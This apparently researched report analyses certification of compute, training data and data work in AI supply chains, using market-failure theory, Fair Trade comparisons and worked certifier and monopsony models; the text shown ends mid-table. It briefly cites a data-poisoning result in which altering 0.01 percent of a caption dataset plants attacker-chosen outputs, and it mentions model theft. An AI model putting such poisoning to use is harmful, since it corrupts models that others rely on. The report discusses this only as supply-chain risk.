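# Certification of compute, training data and labour in AI supply chains

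## The three inputs, their market failures and what a certificate does

Companies that develop AI systems buy three inputs in large quantities: computing power ("compute"), training data, and data work, which is the human labour of labelling, writing, rating or checking data. Buyers often cannot see how an input was produced, and some of the harm from its production or misuse falls on people who had no part in the sale. Certification is one possible remedy. A certifier, which is a body other than the seller, inspects a product, firm or process and issues a certificate stating that it meets a published standard. Some certificates, such as Fair Trade for coffee, also bring the producer a price premium over the same good sold without a certificate.

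A market failure is a situation in which voluntary trade leaves avoidable losses. A certificate helps with some kinds of market failure much more than others, so its usefulness for compute, training data or labour depends on which kind affects that input.

### What developers buy, and from whom

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard et al., 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. The companies far upstream of the model developers include the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services sit between the hardware and the developers. Another branch contains firms that supply data and annotation, such as Scale AI and Mercor. The map is densest around the big model developers and omits private deals, so it probably understates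 how many organisations an input passes through.

A developer either owns its chips or, more commonly, rents time on them from a cloud provider, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Compute is a private good in the economic sense, because nobody else can use a chip while one customer is using it, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. Buyers can easily measure a chip's performance, but it is hard to observe where the chip ends up and how well a data centre guards the models running inside it.

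Both bear on safety. Sellers can lose track of chips, which may then reach users whom a government wants to exclude. US prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, gave manufacturers papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders to send more than $300 million worth of servers on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022). The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute. The low end rests on indictments and press investigations, while the rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling. As for breaches, Sastry and colleagues point out that hackers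 or insiders could steal a trained model and run copies on fairly little hardware, where regulators would struggle to find them.

Developers get training data by scraping the open web, licensing collections, or commissioning new material. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) lists prices from public deals: $5,000 for a HarperCollins book, €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track, $60 million a year from Google to Reddit, and more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp. An intermediary, such as a publisher or platform, usually signs the deal rather than the person who wrote the text.

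Along the way the data often lose their provenance, the record of where they came from and under what permission. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 percent had licence omissions, and the licences that did appear had error rates above 50 percent. A developer using such data may unknowingly break the law or train on sabotaged material. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) discusses a result showing that an attacker who alters just 0.01 percent of an image-caption dataset can make the resulting model give a particular picture a caption of the attacker's choosing.

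Data work includes labelling images, such as drawing boxes around cars. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes workers who also record and transcribe speech, check a model's answers, and probe generative models for harmful outputs (red teaming). Developers hire them through vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI or through task platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) adds Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and ClickWorker, where people work as independent providers without an employer. The lead firm is the company at the top of such a chain, and its purchasing terms shape conditions below it. Outsourcing lets it benefit from the labour without setting the wage or supervising anyone. A due diligence duty, which legally obliges a company to find and reduce harms in its supply chain, would restore some of the lead firm's responsibility for these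 workers.

The safety concern here is less direct. Developers use human rankings of answers to train a reward model, which is then used to train the chatbot, so a worker who guesses or rushes adds errors to the signal meant to make the chatbot behave well. Barclay, Preece and Taylor (2018), in *Defining the Collective Intelligence Supply Chain*, warn that an unvetted crowd can include saboteurs and people without the needed expertise, and they expect fair treatment to reduce dropouts. They base these claims on earlier literature and did not test them. Mistreatment plausibly produces bad labels, but experiments are needed to confirm this.

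### How these markets fail

**Hidden quality.** A developer can test a batch of labels against known answers, but no test of the labels will reveal whether the annotators got the pay they were promised. Economists call this a credence attribute, meaning one the buyer cannot check even after use. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses "credence" only for features that outsiders can detect through many observations or at great cost. It uses "Potemkin attribute" for features that only insiders have information about, such as labour standards during production. An inspector can establish a Potemkin attribute only by getting inside the firm.

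Adverse selection can drive good suppliers out of a market when buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. The problem is especially awkward for data because a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it gives the buyer a chance to copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. Owners therefore show little, buyers offer a price based on average quality, and owners of unusually good datasets have reason to stay out of the market.

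Something similar happens with workers, and Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, measured it in a field experiment on online data entry. Workers chose between a standard piece rate and an hourly wage that Herbst set at random. Herbst then raised the hourly wage of some to the highest level on offer, so that people who had accepted different offers worked for the same pay. Any remaining difference in their output came from differences in which workers each offer had attracted. A 10 percent higher offer attracted a marginal worker whose productivity was higher by 1.9 percent of the mean. Hourly pay itself lowered output by 8.7 percent of the mean. The selection effect remained after controlling for demographics and work experience, so a certificate of a worker's background would not remove it. The loss from selection is small, at about five cents per hour of labour.

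An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a developer rents cheap, poorly guarded data centre space, and someone steals its model and uses it to design a pathogen or a computer virus. The developer saved on rent, but people who never dealt with it bear much of the damage. Giving the developer more information about the data centre's security would only partly solve the problem, because some of the loss falls on others.

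**Monopsony.** In a monopsony a buyer, here often an employer, is large enough to hold down the price it pays. The usual measure is the elasticity of labour supply to the single firm, the percentage change in labour when that firm changes its pay by one percent. If the elasticity is *e*, a firm that uses its power to the full pays

wage = value of the worker's marginal output × *e* / (1 + *e*).

With a very high *e*, the worker gets nearly the whole value. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated an elasticity of around 0.1 on Mechanical Turk from scraped task data and five experiments that randomised pay. At that elasticity, a requester who cuts pay by 10 percent would lose only about 1 percent of the labour, and the formula gives a wage of one eleventh of the output's value. This is a theoretical limit, not an observed wage, since norms and institutions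 can stop firms from paying so little. For labour markets in general, *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) finds a much smaller gap of about 12 percent. Mechanical Turk is also only one platform, and physicians or lawyers who write training examples for Mercor probably have better alternatives.

**Non-rival data.** A good is non-rival if many people can use it at once without using it up. A dataset remains available to others after a developer buys it, unlike a sack of coffee bought by a roaster. Non-rivalry is a property of the good rather than a market failure, but it breaks the ordinary link between price and cost, because one more copy costs almost nothing while the first may have taken years of work. One inspection can cover every later sale of a dataset, which makes certification easier. But licensed and pirated copies are identical, so the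 inspector has to examine records to tell them apart.

| Input | Dominant failure | Also present |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Externality: others bear much of the harm from diversion or theft | Hidden end user and hidden security; few sellers |
| Training data | Hidden quality, leading to adverse selection | Non-rival copies; creators with little bargaining power |
| Data work | Monopsony | Hidden working conditions; hidden worker productivity |

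The table rests on judgement rather than a common measure. With chips, it is often the seller rather than the buyer who lacks information. The seller does not know the buyer's true purpose, so a useful certificate would cover the buyer or the data centre, not the chip.

### What a certificate consists of

Fair Trade coffee, which Dragusanu, Giovannucci and Nunn (2014) describe in *The Economics of Fair Trade*, has all the parts of a certification scheme. Fairtrade International sets and publishes the **standard**. FLO-CERT, a separate certification company, carries out the **inspection** at the producer organisation and issues a certificate that usually lasts a year. Shoppers can see from the **label** that the coffee came from certified trade. Since 2004 the producer organisation has paid a **fee** for application, certification and renewal. The buyer pays a **premium** to the cooperative,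 whose members vote on how to spend it. The **sanction** for a producer who fails re-inspection is loss of the certificate, and with it the right to sell on Fair Trade terms.

Cihon and colleagues argued in 2021 that AI certification, when it works, reduces information gaps between a firm's insiders and outsiders. Firms then have a reason to improve, because they get credit for meeting the standard and risk exposure if they don't. Certification can fail in two ways. A firm may be certified without meeting the standard, as when a data vendor prepares one tidy office for the inspector. Or it may meet a standard that doesn't achieve its purpose, as when a rule requires written contracts but the contracts set very low pay. Cihon and colleagues recommend guarding against the first problem with continuous assessment by independent assessors who gather their own evidence, and with serious consequences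 for failing. They also cite studies in which firms with ISO 14001, an environmental management certificate, had better environmental practices and performance. That evidence is a correlation, and well-run firms may be more likely to apply.

Much of the confusion about "fair trade for AI" comes from conflating two kinds of scheme. In the first, the certifier publishes a finding and leaves the price to the parties. In the second, the certifier also requires buyers to pay a premium, a price floor (a minimum price or wage), or both. Fair Trade coffee has both, and in the 2014 account the floor was 140 cents a pound and the premium 20 cents. A Fair Trade buyer therefore paid 160 cents when the market price was 100, and 220 when it was 200. Three schemes for AI inputs have no such fixed premium: Fairwork, which scores companies on working conditions; Fairly Trained, which certifies the use of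 licensed training data; and the US government's approval programme for data centres.

A certificate that provides information works fairly well when the problem is hidden quality, as it is with training data. It does little directly about monopsony. If a platform's workers have nowhere else to work, publishing their wage does not raise it unless a customer, a union or a regulator acts on the information.

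### Who could gain

The certifier earns fees whether or not conditions improve. A developer may gain reputation, lower legal risk and perhaps better data. A supplier, such as an annotation vendor or a data centre, may win contracts or charge more. An intermediary between supplier and developer may keep part of any premium the developer pays. Workers and creators gain only as far as money or better conditions reach them, and the public gains if certification reduces theft, sabotage and unlawful use.

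Pass-through is the share of a premium that reaches the worker, creator or supplier it is meant for. If a developer pays an extra dollar per hour for certified annotation and 30 cents reaches the annotator, the pass-through is 30 percent. Existing data deals, which mostly carry no certificate premium, suggest a low starting point. Of 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 paid the original creators. Jia and colleagues found that 6 of 73 deals shared revenue with contributors. Only one of the six had a public figure, $2,500, while the deals without sharing had $677.3 million in disclosed revenue. Some creators have better terms. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with authors, and journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25 percent after union pressure. In both cases, a contract or collective bargaining secured the money.

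Producers earn the premium only on output they sell at the certified price, and Dragusanu and colleagues note that certified coffee is not guaranteed a Fair Trade buyer. Certifying more than can be sold on certified terms is called excess certification. It could happen to an annotation vendor as easily as to a coffee cooperative if the vendor paid the fee on its whole workforce but collected the premium on only a few contracts.

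### The comparison with Fair Trade

Barclay and colleagues credit a 2013 article by Paul Groth with proposing a "fair trade certificate for data". By 2023 Chan and colleagues had applied the fair trade comparison to training data for large AI models. They proposed a public data trust that would collect web data and human feedback and license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue. A developer that agreed to use only the trust's data, and to let the trust verify this, could display a certificate. The developer would bear the cost, mainly royalties and compliance. The royalties would go to public funds, such as one giving grants to artists, rather than to each creator whose work was in the dataset.

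Chan and colleagues set three conditions for the certificate to work:

1. Consumers can easily distinguish certified developers from the others.
2. Some consumers care about the difference.
3. Those consumers have enough buying power to offset the developer's added cost.

The first condition looks easy to meet, since a chatbot's page has room for a label. For the second, they cite public concern about privacy and controversies over unpaid use of data. This evidence shows that people have opinions, but not that they would pay. Their argument leaves the third condition open.

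All three also assume that the trust can detect cheating. The trust would plant secret inputs and answers in the data, which a model trained on them should reproduce. To check that the developer used nothing else, it would rerun selected stretches of training from saved copies of the model. Chan and colleagues concede that they do not know whether any planting method meets all their requirements, and that the second check has no formal guarantee of security.

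The third condition is harder to meet for AI than for coffee. A roaster can certify a few sacks for the customers who care and sell the rest uncertified, but a developer under the trust's rules has to train an entire model on approved data. If only a tenth of its users would pay more for that, their extra payments must cover the cost of making the whole model compliant, or the developer must train a second, uncertified model for everyone else.

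## Theory: hidden quality, certification fees and free entry

If enough buyers care how a supplier collected its data or treated its annotators, a certificate can enable sales that hidden quality had prevented. Whether suppliers keep any of the gain depends on what the certifier chooses to reveal and how many suppliers can get certified. Under some fairly ordinary conditions, certification fees absorb all of it.

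### Akerlof's market for lemons

In George Akerlof's 1970 "lemons" model, the seller knows what a good is worth and the buyer does not. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) restate the model's assumptions in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*. The good is worth somewhat less to its owner than to the buyer, so every sale would create value. The buyer pays the average worth of the goods on offer, knowing that owners sell only if the price is at least what the good is worth to them.

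Suppose three vendors each have a dataset to sell, and the datasets are worth $100,000, $60,000 and $20,000 to a developer. The vendors could put them to other uses worth 80 percent as much, or $80,000, $48,000 and $16,000. Selling all three would create $36,000 of value. The developer cannot tell the datasets apart and offers their average value, $60,000, for each, so the vendor with the best one withdraws. The remaining two are worth $40,000 on average, so the developer lowers its offer to that and the vendor with the middle one withdraws too. Only the worst dataset sells, and $32,000 of the possible gain is lost.

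Now a truthful certifier offers to report each dataset's worth for $5,000. The best vendor sells for $100,000 and keeps $95,000 after the fee, and the middle vendor sells for $60,000 and keeps $55,000. Both do better than if they had held on to their data. The worst vendor skips certification and sells for up to $20,000. All three datasets sell, and the fees total $10,000. If the fee were $15,000, the middle vendor would be left with $45,000 and would drop out again.

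If vendors could prove their quality for free, they would disclose it without being forced. The best would disclose so that buyers didn't take them for average, then the next best would do the same, until buyers assumed that any seller who stayed quiet was the worst. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the conditions for this "unravelling", including that disclosure is free, that buyers will pay for every improvement in quality, and that they draw the right conclusion when a seller stays quiet. In practice, restaurants have mostly not published their hygiene reports until regulators made them.

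A costly certificate can also damage a market that was working. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim trace the harm to its effect on the sellers who remain uncertified. In the three-dataset example, if the vendors would accept $50,000, $45,000 and $10,000, all three sell at the average price of $60,000. When a $30,000 certificate becomes available, the best vendor buys it, because it leaves them with $70,000 after the fee instead of $60,000. The average price for the other two then falls to $40,000. The middle vendor, who wants at least $45,000, refuses to sell at that price and cannot profitably certify either. The best vendor gains $10,000, but a worthwhile sale is lost and $30,000 is spent on inspection.

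### A monopoly certifier that reveals nothing

So far the certifier has been honest and has charged a given fee. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, considered a monopoly certifier that chooses its fee and how much of its findings to publish. In the simplest case, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each seller knows its own quality, and an unsold good is worth nothing to the seller. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect the good to be worth.

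1. The certifier sets a fee of 0.5 and gives the same certificate, reading only "certified", to every seller who pays.
2. Buyers presume that an uncertified good is the worst possible, worth 0.
3. Practically every seller therefore pays the fee.
4. Since certified goods now include every level of quality, they are worth 0.5 on average, and buyers bid 0.5.
5. Each seller receives 0.5 and has paid 0.5. Refusing the certificate would also have left it with nothing, so no seller gains by refusing.

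The certifier captures the entire gain from trade, and buyers learn nothing. In this case the sellers would have been better off without the certifier, because they would have kept the 0.5 that buyers would have paid for an unlabelled good.

The certifier would earn much less if it reported exact quality. With a fee *F*, a seller of quality *x* nets *x* − *F* from a certified good. If every seller below *x* goes uncertified, an uncertified good sells for *x*/2. The seller who is indifferent has *x* = 2*F*, so a share 1 − 2*F* of sellers pay and revenue is *F*(1 − 2*F*). The maximum revenue, at a fee of 0.25, is 0.125, which is a quarter of what the certifier earns by revealing nothing.

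After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators concerned about rating agencies proposed flat, up-front fees so that an agency could not charge more for a better grade. Pollrich and Strausz find that such a rule would not change a monopoly certifier's profit. A certifier free to vary its fee can report quality exactly and charge each seller its full gain. With a flat fee, it earns the same profit by pooling good sellers with bad ones, so buyers learn less.

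A certifier's profit depends on what buyers think of sellers without a certificate. If a seller does not know its own quality, buyers can infer nothing about that quality from the lack of a certificate. Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Sell Hard Information* that the certifier earns nothing in this version of Lizzeri's model. In their own model, sellers also start out ignorant of their quality, but they can buy a test in secret and hide a bad score. The certifier then makes money, although the information has no social value. They conclude that a profitable certification industry is not in itself evidence that certification helps anyone but the certifier.

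*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) shows how much a certifier's revenue can depend on what buyers believe. A plot of land is worth 1 if the ground is stable and 0 if not, and everyone puts the chance of stability at 3/4. An engineer offers an accurate report for 3/4. If builders expect every owner to buy it, they assume that land without a report is unstable, so the owner is willing to pay the full 3/4. If they expect nobody to buy it, the land sells for 3/4 without a report. Buying the report would then raise the owner's expected price by only 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, so the engineer sells nothing. At a price just under 3/16, the owner would buy the report under either belief.

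When the land needs to pass only one of two tests, for sinkholes or for compaction, the engineer can raise the guaranteed amount to about 1/4 by selling a separate report on each. Selling separate reports does not help when the land has to pass both. Most data certificates would probably require both, since a developer wants a dataset that is properly licensed and free of sabotage.

Certification often both reveals what the seller already knows and uncovers what nobody knows yet. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz 2026) concludes that a monopoly certifier will fully reveal what sellers know but produce too little new information. It can get sellers to reveal what they know by offering an uninformative certificate at many prices and letting buyers see which price each seller chose. A seller confident of its quality picks a high price, and the certifier collects the value of the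 revelation. New test results are less profitable because a seller with good prospects gains more from a revealing test, and the certifier has to leave it some profit to stop it from choosing a cheaper option. This is worrying for training data, because a vendor that scraped its collection may not know whether someone has tampered with it, and under the model a monopoly certifier would do too little testing to find out.

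### Minimum standards, and why "pass" can be enough

Lizzeri's certifier discloses some information when disclosing none would let through goods that are not worth supplying. If delivery costs 0.2 in the example, goods worth less than 0.2 should not be sold. If the certifier passes everyone, certified goods sell for 0.5, sellers keep 0.3 after delivery, and 0.3 is the highest fee they will pay. If it passes only goods worth at least 0.2, the average value rises to 0.6 and the fee to 0.4. Four fifths of sellers pay that fee, so the certifier earns 0.32, which is the whole gain available from efficient trade. The certifier therefore chooses the minimum standard, and buyers learn only that a certified good is worth at least 0.2.

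The standard in this example is efficient, but it need not be. In *Test Design*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) expect pass/fail tests to dominate when sellers choose what to have tested. They find that a standard higher than sellers choose would make the market more efficient and reduce wasteful testing. A monopoly certifier does set a higher standard, but it does so for revenue, and fewer sellers get tested.

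A certifier can issue vague labels without exploiting anyone. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) assumes a certifier that wants only to inform the public, and finds that it still withholds detail. Applying is costly, so middling sellers will not apply just to prove that they are middling. If quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4, exact grading attracts only the top fifth of sellers, while a pass mark at 0.5 attracts the whole top half. The average squared error in buyers' estimates is about 0.043 under exact grades and 0.021 under pass/fail. When applying costs less than about 0.3, exact grades give the smaller error, though a pass/fail scheme that adds exact grades for the best sellers does better still.

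Harbaugh and Rasmusen also looked at environmental labels. Only 5 of the 174 voluntary labels used fine-grained grades, compared with all 5 of the mandatory ones. Five is a small sample, and governments may prefer to mandate labels for things that are easy to measure, but the pattern fits the theory, since a mandatory scheme doesn't need to grade mediocre products generously to get them to take part.

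### What rival certifiers change

A certificate that reveals nothing is vulnerable to a competing certifier. A seller of quality 1 pays 0.5 to be taken for average. If a rival certifier charges 0.3 and reports exact quality, that seller nets 0.7 by switching. Once the best sellers switch, the goods left under the old certificate are worth less than 0.5 on average, and its issuer has to cut the fee or reveal more. The next-best sellers then have the same reason to switch. Lizzeri shows that this kind of competition can lead to full disclosure.

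According to Dranove and Jin's survey, competing certifiers still reveal less than full information unless competition is perfect, because noisy grades bring in more money from weak sellers. Sellers can also shop around for a better grade. Suppose a vendor's true score is 50 and two honest certifiers are each equally likely, independently, to report 40 or 60. If the vendor gets both reports and publishes the better one, it shows 60 three times out of four. Its published score averages 55, which overstates its quality even though both certifiers are unbiased.

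In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), noise also prevents the certifier from capturing the full surplus. The certifier still prefers a noisier rating, and its certificate still separates sellers roughly at the average.

### Incentives to improve

Vendors' quality has been fixed up to this point. In Albano and Lizzeri (2001), *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, the seller chooses quality at a cost. Without a certifier, buyers cannot see quality and will not pay more for it, so the seller supplies the lowest quality. A monopoly certifier raises quality and makes the market more efficient, but quality remains below what sellers would supply if buyers could see it themselves.

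McClure's slides on the model (2015), *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, attribute the problem to the certifier's fee, which takes part of the higher price that a better product earns. Suppose sellers' efficiency *t* is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and quality *θ* costs a seller *θ*²/2 + (1 − *t*)*θ*. With full information, each seller would supply *θ* = *t*. Under the monopoly certifier's best plan, sellers with *t* above one half supply *θ* = 2*t* − 1 and the rest supply zero quality. Only the most efficient seller supplies the same quality as under full information. A seller with *t* = 0.8 supplies 0.6 instead of 0.8, and average quality across the market falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

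In an earlier version, Albano and Lizzeri's *A monopolistic market for certification* (1997), sellers under a monopoly certifier produce the quality that a single powerful buyer would have chosen. If data workers or vendors in an AI supply chain already face a dominant developer, a monopoly certifier is therefore an unpromising remedy.

### Bribed and lenient certifiers

A certifier might also sell a false certificate for a bribe, a possibility Pollrich and Wagner (2013) model in *Informational opacity and honest certification*. In their model, buyers discover a good's true quality after using it, and never trust the certifier again if the certificate was false. The certifier therefore stays honest when its future profits are worth more than the bribe. A certifier that expects $200,000 a year in profit and discounts the future at 10 percent a year has about $2 million to lose. A vendor could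 profitably bribe it for a false certificate worth $3 million, but not for one worth $1 million.

Coarse or noisy certificates can therefore be useful. They narrow the price gap between a good grade and a poor one, so a vendor will pay less to move from one to the other. High fees can also help. Pollrich and Wagner cite a 2005 model by Roland Strausz in which an impatient certifier charges more than the ordinary monopoly price to stay credible. By the same reasoning, a price war between certifiers would leave each with less to lose by giving up its credibility.

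The assumption that buyers discover false certification is weak for data work. A developer may eventually notice mislabelled images, but annotators' pay is a credence attribute, which buyers cannot observe even after using the data. A certifier that takes a bribe to lie about pay therefore keeps its reputation unless a journalist, a union or a former employee exposes the lie.

Certifiers can be lenient without being bribed. Dranove and Jin mention smog inspectors who pass failing cars because drivers return to a garage known for easy passes. Motor vehicle departments respond by sending in cars anonymously. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, explain why such a certifier aims for a moderate reputation for accuracy. Greater accuracy attracts good sellers because it makes the certificate more valuable, but too much deters bad sellers, who want to share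 that value without getting caught. With a fixed fee, profit depends on the number of applicants, and it is highest when the certifier's reputation for accuracy is moderate. A certifier that has become stricter than is profitable will therefore put in less effort.

In Bouvard and Levy's model, whether a second certifier helps depends on whether sellers can hold both certificates. If they must choose one, good sellers pick the more accurate certifier and bad sellers have to follow, so both certifiers have reason to be careful. If sellers can get both at little extra cost, the certifiers share the same customers, and each becomes more lenient than a monopoly would be. The second case is probably the relevant one here, because an annotation vendor can easily display several badges on its website.

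Barnett (2012), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, argues that a dominant certifier can let quality decline until users are just short of leaving, because a newcomer needs years to build a reputation and users find it costly to switch. Barnett sees a partial remedy in non-profit, mutual and partnership forms, which limit how much money the people in charge can take out. These forms appear to go with fewer failures, though Barnett does not think the association is strong enough to justify requiring them.

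### Free entry and the disappearing premium

Suppliers may not gain from certification even when the certifier is honest, cheap and accurate. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2014) derives a condition under which suppliers' expected gain is zero, assuming only that anyone who meets the standard may join.

Let *c* be the cost of certification per unit of output, which the supplier pays on everything it certifies. Let *m* be the expected premium on a unit sold under the certified terms, and *s* the share of certified output that finds such a buyer. The expected net benefit per certified unit is

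*s* × *m* − *c*.

While this is positive, more suppliers apply. Demand for certified goods does not grow just because supply has, so each newcomer lowers the share that everyone sells. Entry stops when the benefit reaches zero, at

*s* = *c* / *m*.

Suppose certifying data work costs a vendor $0.10 per hour of labour and developers pay $1 extra for a certified hour. Vendors keep joining until only 10 percent of certified hours sell as certified. Doubling the premium to $2 halves the share to 5 percent. The table assumes that developers want one million certified hours whatever the premium, which is generous, since a higher price would normally deter some of them.

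| Premium per hour | Share sold as certified | Hours certified | Premiums paid to vendors | Fees paid by vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 20% | 5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $1.00 | 10% | 10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $2.00 | 5% | 20 million | $2 million | $2 million |

Every extra dollar developers pay is spent on inspecting hours that will sell at the ordinary price. If certifiers compete, this money only covers the cost of the inspections, but de Janvry and colleagues note that certifiers with market power become the ultimate beneficiaries. Certifiers also have little reason to limit how much they certify, since those working in the coffee-growing countries earn a fee for each certification.

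Zero is the average gain from certification across vendors. A vendor that sells 30 percent of its certified hours on certified terms makes $0.20 on each hour it certifies, and one that sells none loses $0.10. Gains also vary by year if the scheme has a price floor, because a floor is worth a lot when market rates are low and nothing when they are high. Suppose the premium is $1.80 in low-rate years and $0.20 in high-rate years, with equal odds. At a 10 percent share, vendors gain $0.08 per certified hour in a low-rate year and lose $0.08 in a high-rate year. The floor then works as insurance that vendors buy with their certification fees. De Janvry and colleagues test these predictions on sales records from Central American coffee cooperatives.

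Workers could fare better or worse than vendors. A coffee cooperative belongs to its growers, so the same people pay the fee and receive the premium. An annotation vendor is a separate company from its annotators. If it is allowed to keep the premium, vendors will use up the money competing for certified contracts, and none of it will reach the annotators' pay. A vendor required to pass on the full premium has to recover its fee elsewhere, perhaps from the annotators' base wage.

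The derivation relies on a few assumptions:

- Entry is open to every supplier that meets the standard.
- Demand at the certified price is limited.
- Suppliers pay for certification, and pay on all the output they certify.
- All suppliers are alike and sell the same share.

Vendors profit when the scheme caps entry. If it admits only the one million hours that developers want, every certified hour sells with the $1 premium and vendors clear $0.90 on each. If the cap is two million hours, half sell and vendors clear an average of $0.40 per certified hour. But De Janvry and colleagues observe in a footnote that producers would be willing to pay for access under a cap, which creates an incentive for side payments that open entry does not. A place under the tighter cap is worth $0.90 an hour to a vendor, and the certifier decides who gets one. Pollrich and Wagner model bribery in this situation.

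### Few buyers, and expert ones

In most of these models, there are many buyers who know nothing about a product beyond its label. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, is a large customer with engineers who can test what they buy. The closest analogy in this literature is the car industry, where a handful of manufacturers buy parts from many suppliers. Stahl and Strausz base their work on certification in that industry on EDAG, a German engineering company with a certification division.

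Lizzeri's certifier has less power where the developer has the expertise to check quality itself. A vendor with excellent labels can offer the developer a trial batch instead of paying 0.5 to pass for average. The trial serves the same purpose as a rival certifier, and the best vendors leave the uninformative scheme first. A trial does not help with credence attributes such as annotators' pay, but the certifier can charge for certifying these only if the developer's suspicion would cost the vendor money. A developer that does not mind how little the annotators earn will pay the same for uncertified work, so the certificate is worth nothing to the vendor.

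Having few buyers could also prevent excess certification. A developer can promise a vendor 500,000 certified hours before the inspection, and the vendor can certify only those hours. Coffee cooperatives, by contrast, certify first and look for buyers afterwards. But a large developer can offer the $1 premium and negotiate the base rate down by 80 cents, so the vendor gains little even if it sells every hour it certifies. And where vendors certify in the hope of a contract, losing one big customer could remove most of the demand for certified hours.

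The developer could pay for the inspection itself, which would remove the vendor's wasted fees. But according to Stahl and Strausz (2017), this would also make a missing certificate less informative. When sellers pay for certification, buyers can infer that a seller without a certificate probably has something to hide, but they can't infer this if buyers pay, because a certificate may be missing only because nobody ordered one. Stahl and Strausz also find that a certifier selling to buyers has an incentive to keep the market opaque, since transparency would reduce demand for its reports.

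Of the three inputs, data work comes closest to the free-entry model, because a new annotation vendor needs little capital and many vendors compete for the same contracts. The model needs adjusting for training data, because one certificate covers every later licence of the same dataset. If certifying a dataset costs $20,000 and each certified licence brings in an extra $5,000, owners keep certifying datasets until the average certified dataset sells only four licences. The extra revenue then just covers the total certification fees, including fees for datasets that nobody licenses, so owners gain nothing on average.

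Compute fits the theory worst. Few companies can build a large data centre, so newcomers will not quickly compete away a price premium for secure ones, and the existing cloud providers would probably keep much of it. Customers also have little reason to avoid an uncertified data centre, because they do not bear all the harm from model theft.

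## Theory: certificates compared with wage floors, taxes and mandatory standards

When an employer holds wages down or a purchase harms third parties, a certificate helps only if buyers choose to spend money on the problem. Wage floors, taxes, liability and mandatory standards don't depend on that choice, but they have their own drawbacks, and some need inspectors as much as certificates do.

### One employer and four remedies

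Suppose one company is the only employer of annotators in a town. It pays everyone the same hourly wage, and to attract *L* hours of work a day it has to offer

*w* = 2 + 0.02*L*.

Nobody works for less than $2 an hour, and each dollar above that brings in another 50 hours of annotation. An hour of annotation is worth $10 to the company. At a wage of $10, the company would attract 400 hours, and all the work worth doing would get done.

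The company earns more by hiring fewer hours. Its daily profit is (10 − *w*) × *L*, or 8*L* − 0.02*L*², which peaks at 200 hours. At that point it pays $6 an hour and earns $4 × 200 = $800 a day. One more hour would cost about $6 in wages, plus $4 because the company would have to pay 2 cents more for each of the other 200 hours. The total of $10 equals what the extra hour is worth to the company. The 200 hours it doesn't hire would have created $400 of value a day.

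**A premium paid to the employer.** Developers now pay the company $1 extra for each certified hour, and the certificate sets no wage requirement. An hour is worth $11 to the company, so its profit is 9*L* − 0.02*L*², which peaks at 225 hours and a wage of $6.50. Workers get 50 cents of each extra dollar and the company keeps the rest. The company also profits from the extra hours, so its daily profit rises by $212.50. Workers' gain, measured as pay above the least they would have accepted, rises by $106.25.

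**A premium paid to the workers.** Developers could instead send the dollar directly to the annotators. But annotators would then accept a dollar less from the company, so the base wage needed to attract *L* hours falls to 1 + 0.02*L*. The company's profit is again 9*L* − 0.02*L*², so it again chooses 225 hours. It pays a base wage of $5.50, and workers receive $6.50 in total, as before. An auditor who confirmed that every annotator had received the full dollar could still miss the 50-cent cut in base pay.

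**A legal wage floor** of $8 an hour stops the company from holding the wage down by hiring less, because each hour up to the 300th costs exactly $8. Each hour is worth $10 to the company, so it hires all 300. Pay and employment both rise. Profit falls to $600, and the workers' gain rises by $500. A floor of $10 would bring in all 400 hours and leave the company with no profit, and a floor of $10.50 would close it down. Legislators therefore need to know roughly what the work is worth. They also need the work to stay in the country, which is a serious problem for annotation because a developer can send the next batch abroad.

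**A voluntary certificate that requires $8.** The company can refuse the certificate and keep earning $800. If it joins and receives a premium of *p* per hour, it earns (10 + *p* − 8) × 300, which reaches $800 only if *p* is at least $0.67. At that premium, developers pay an extra $200 a day, equal to the profit the company gives up by joining. If certification costs the company $0.10 an hour, the premium has to be $0.77.

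| Remedy | Workers' hourly pay | Hours a day | Employer's daily profit | Premiums paid by developers | Rise in workers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | 200 | $800 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 premium, to employer or workers | $6.50 | 225 | $1,012.50 | $225 | $106.25 |
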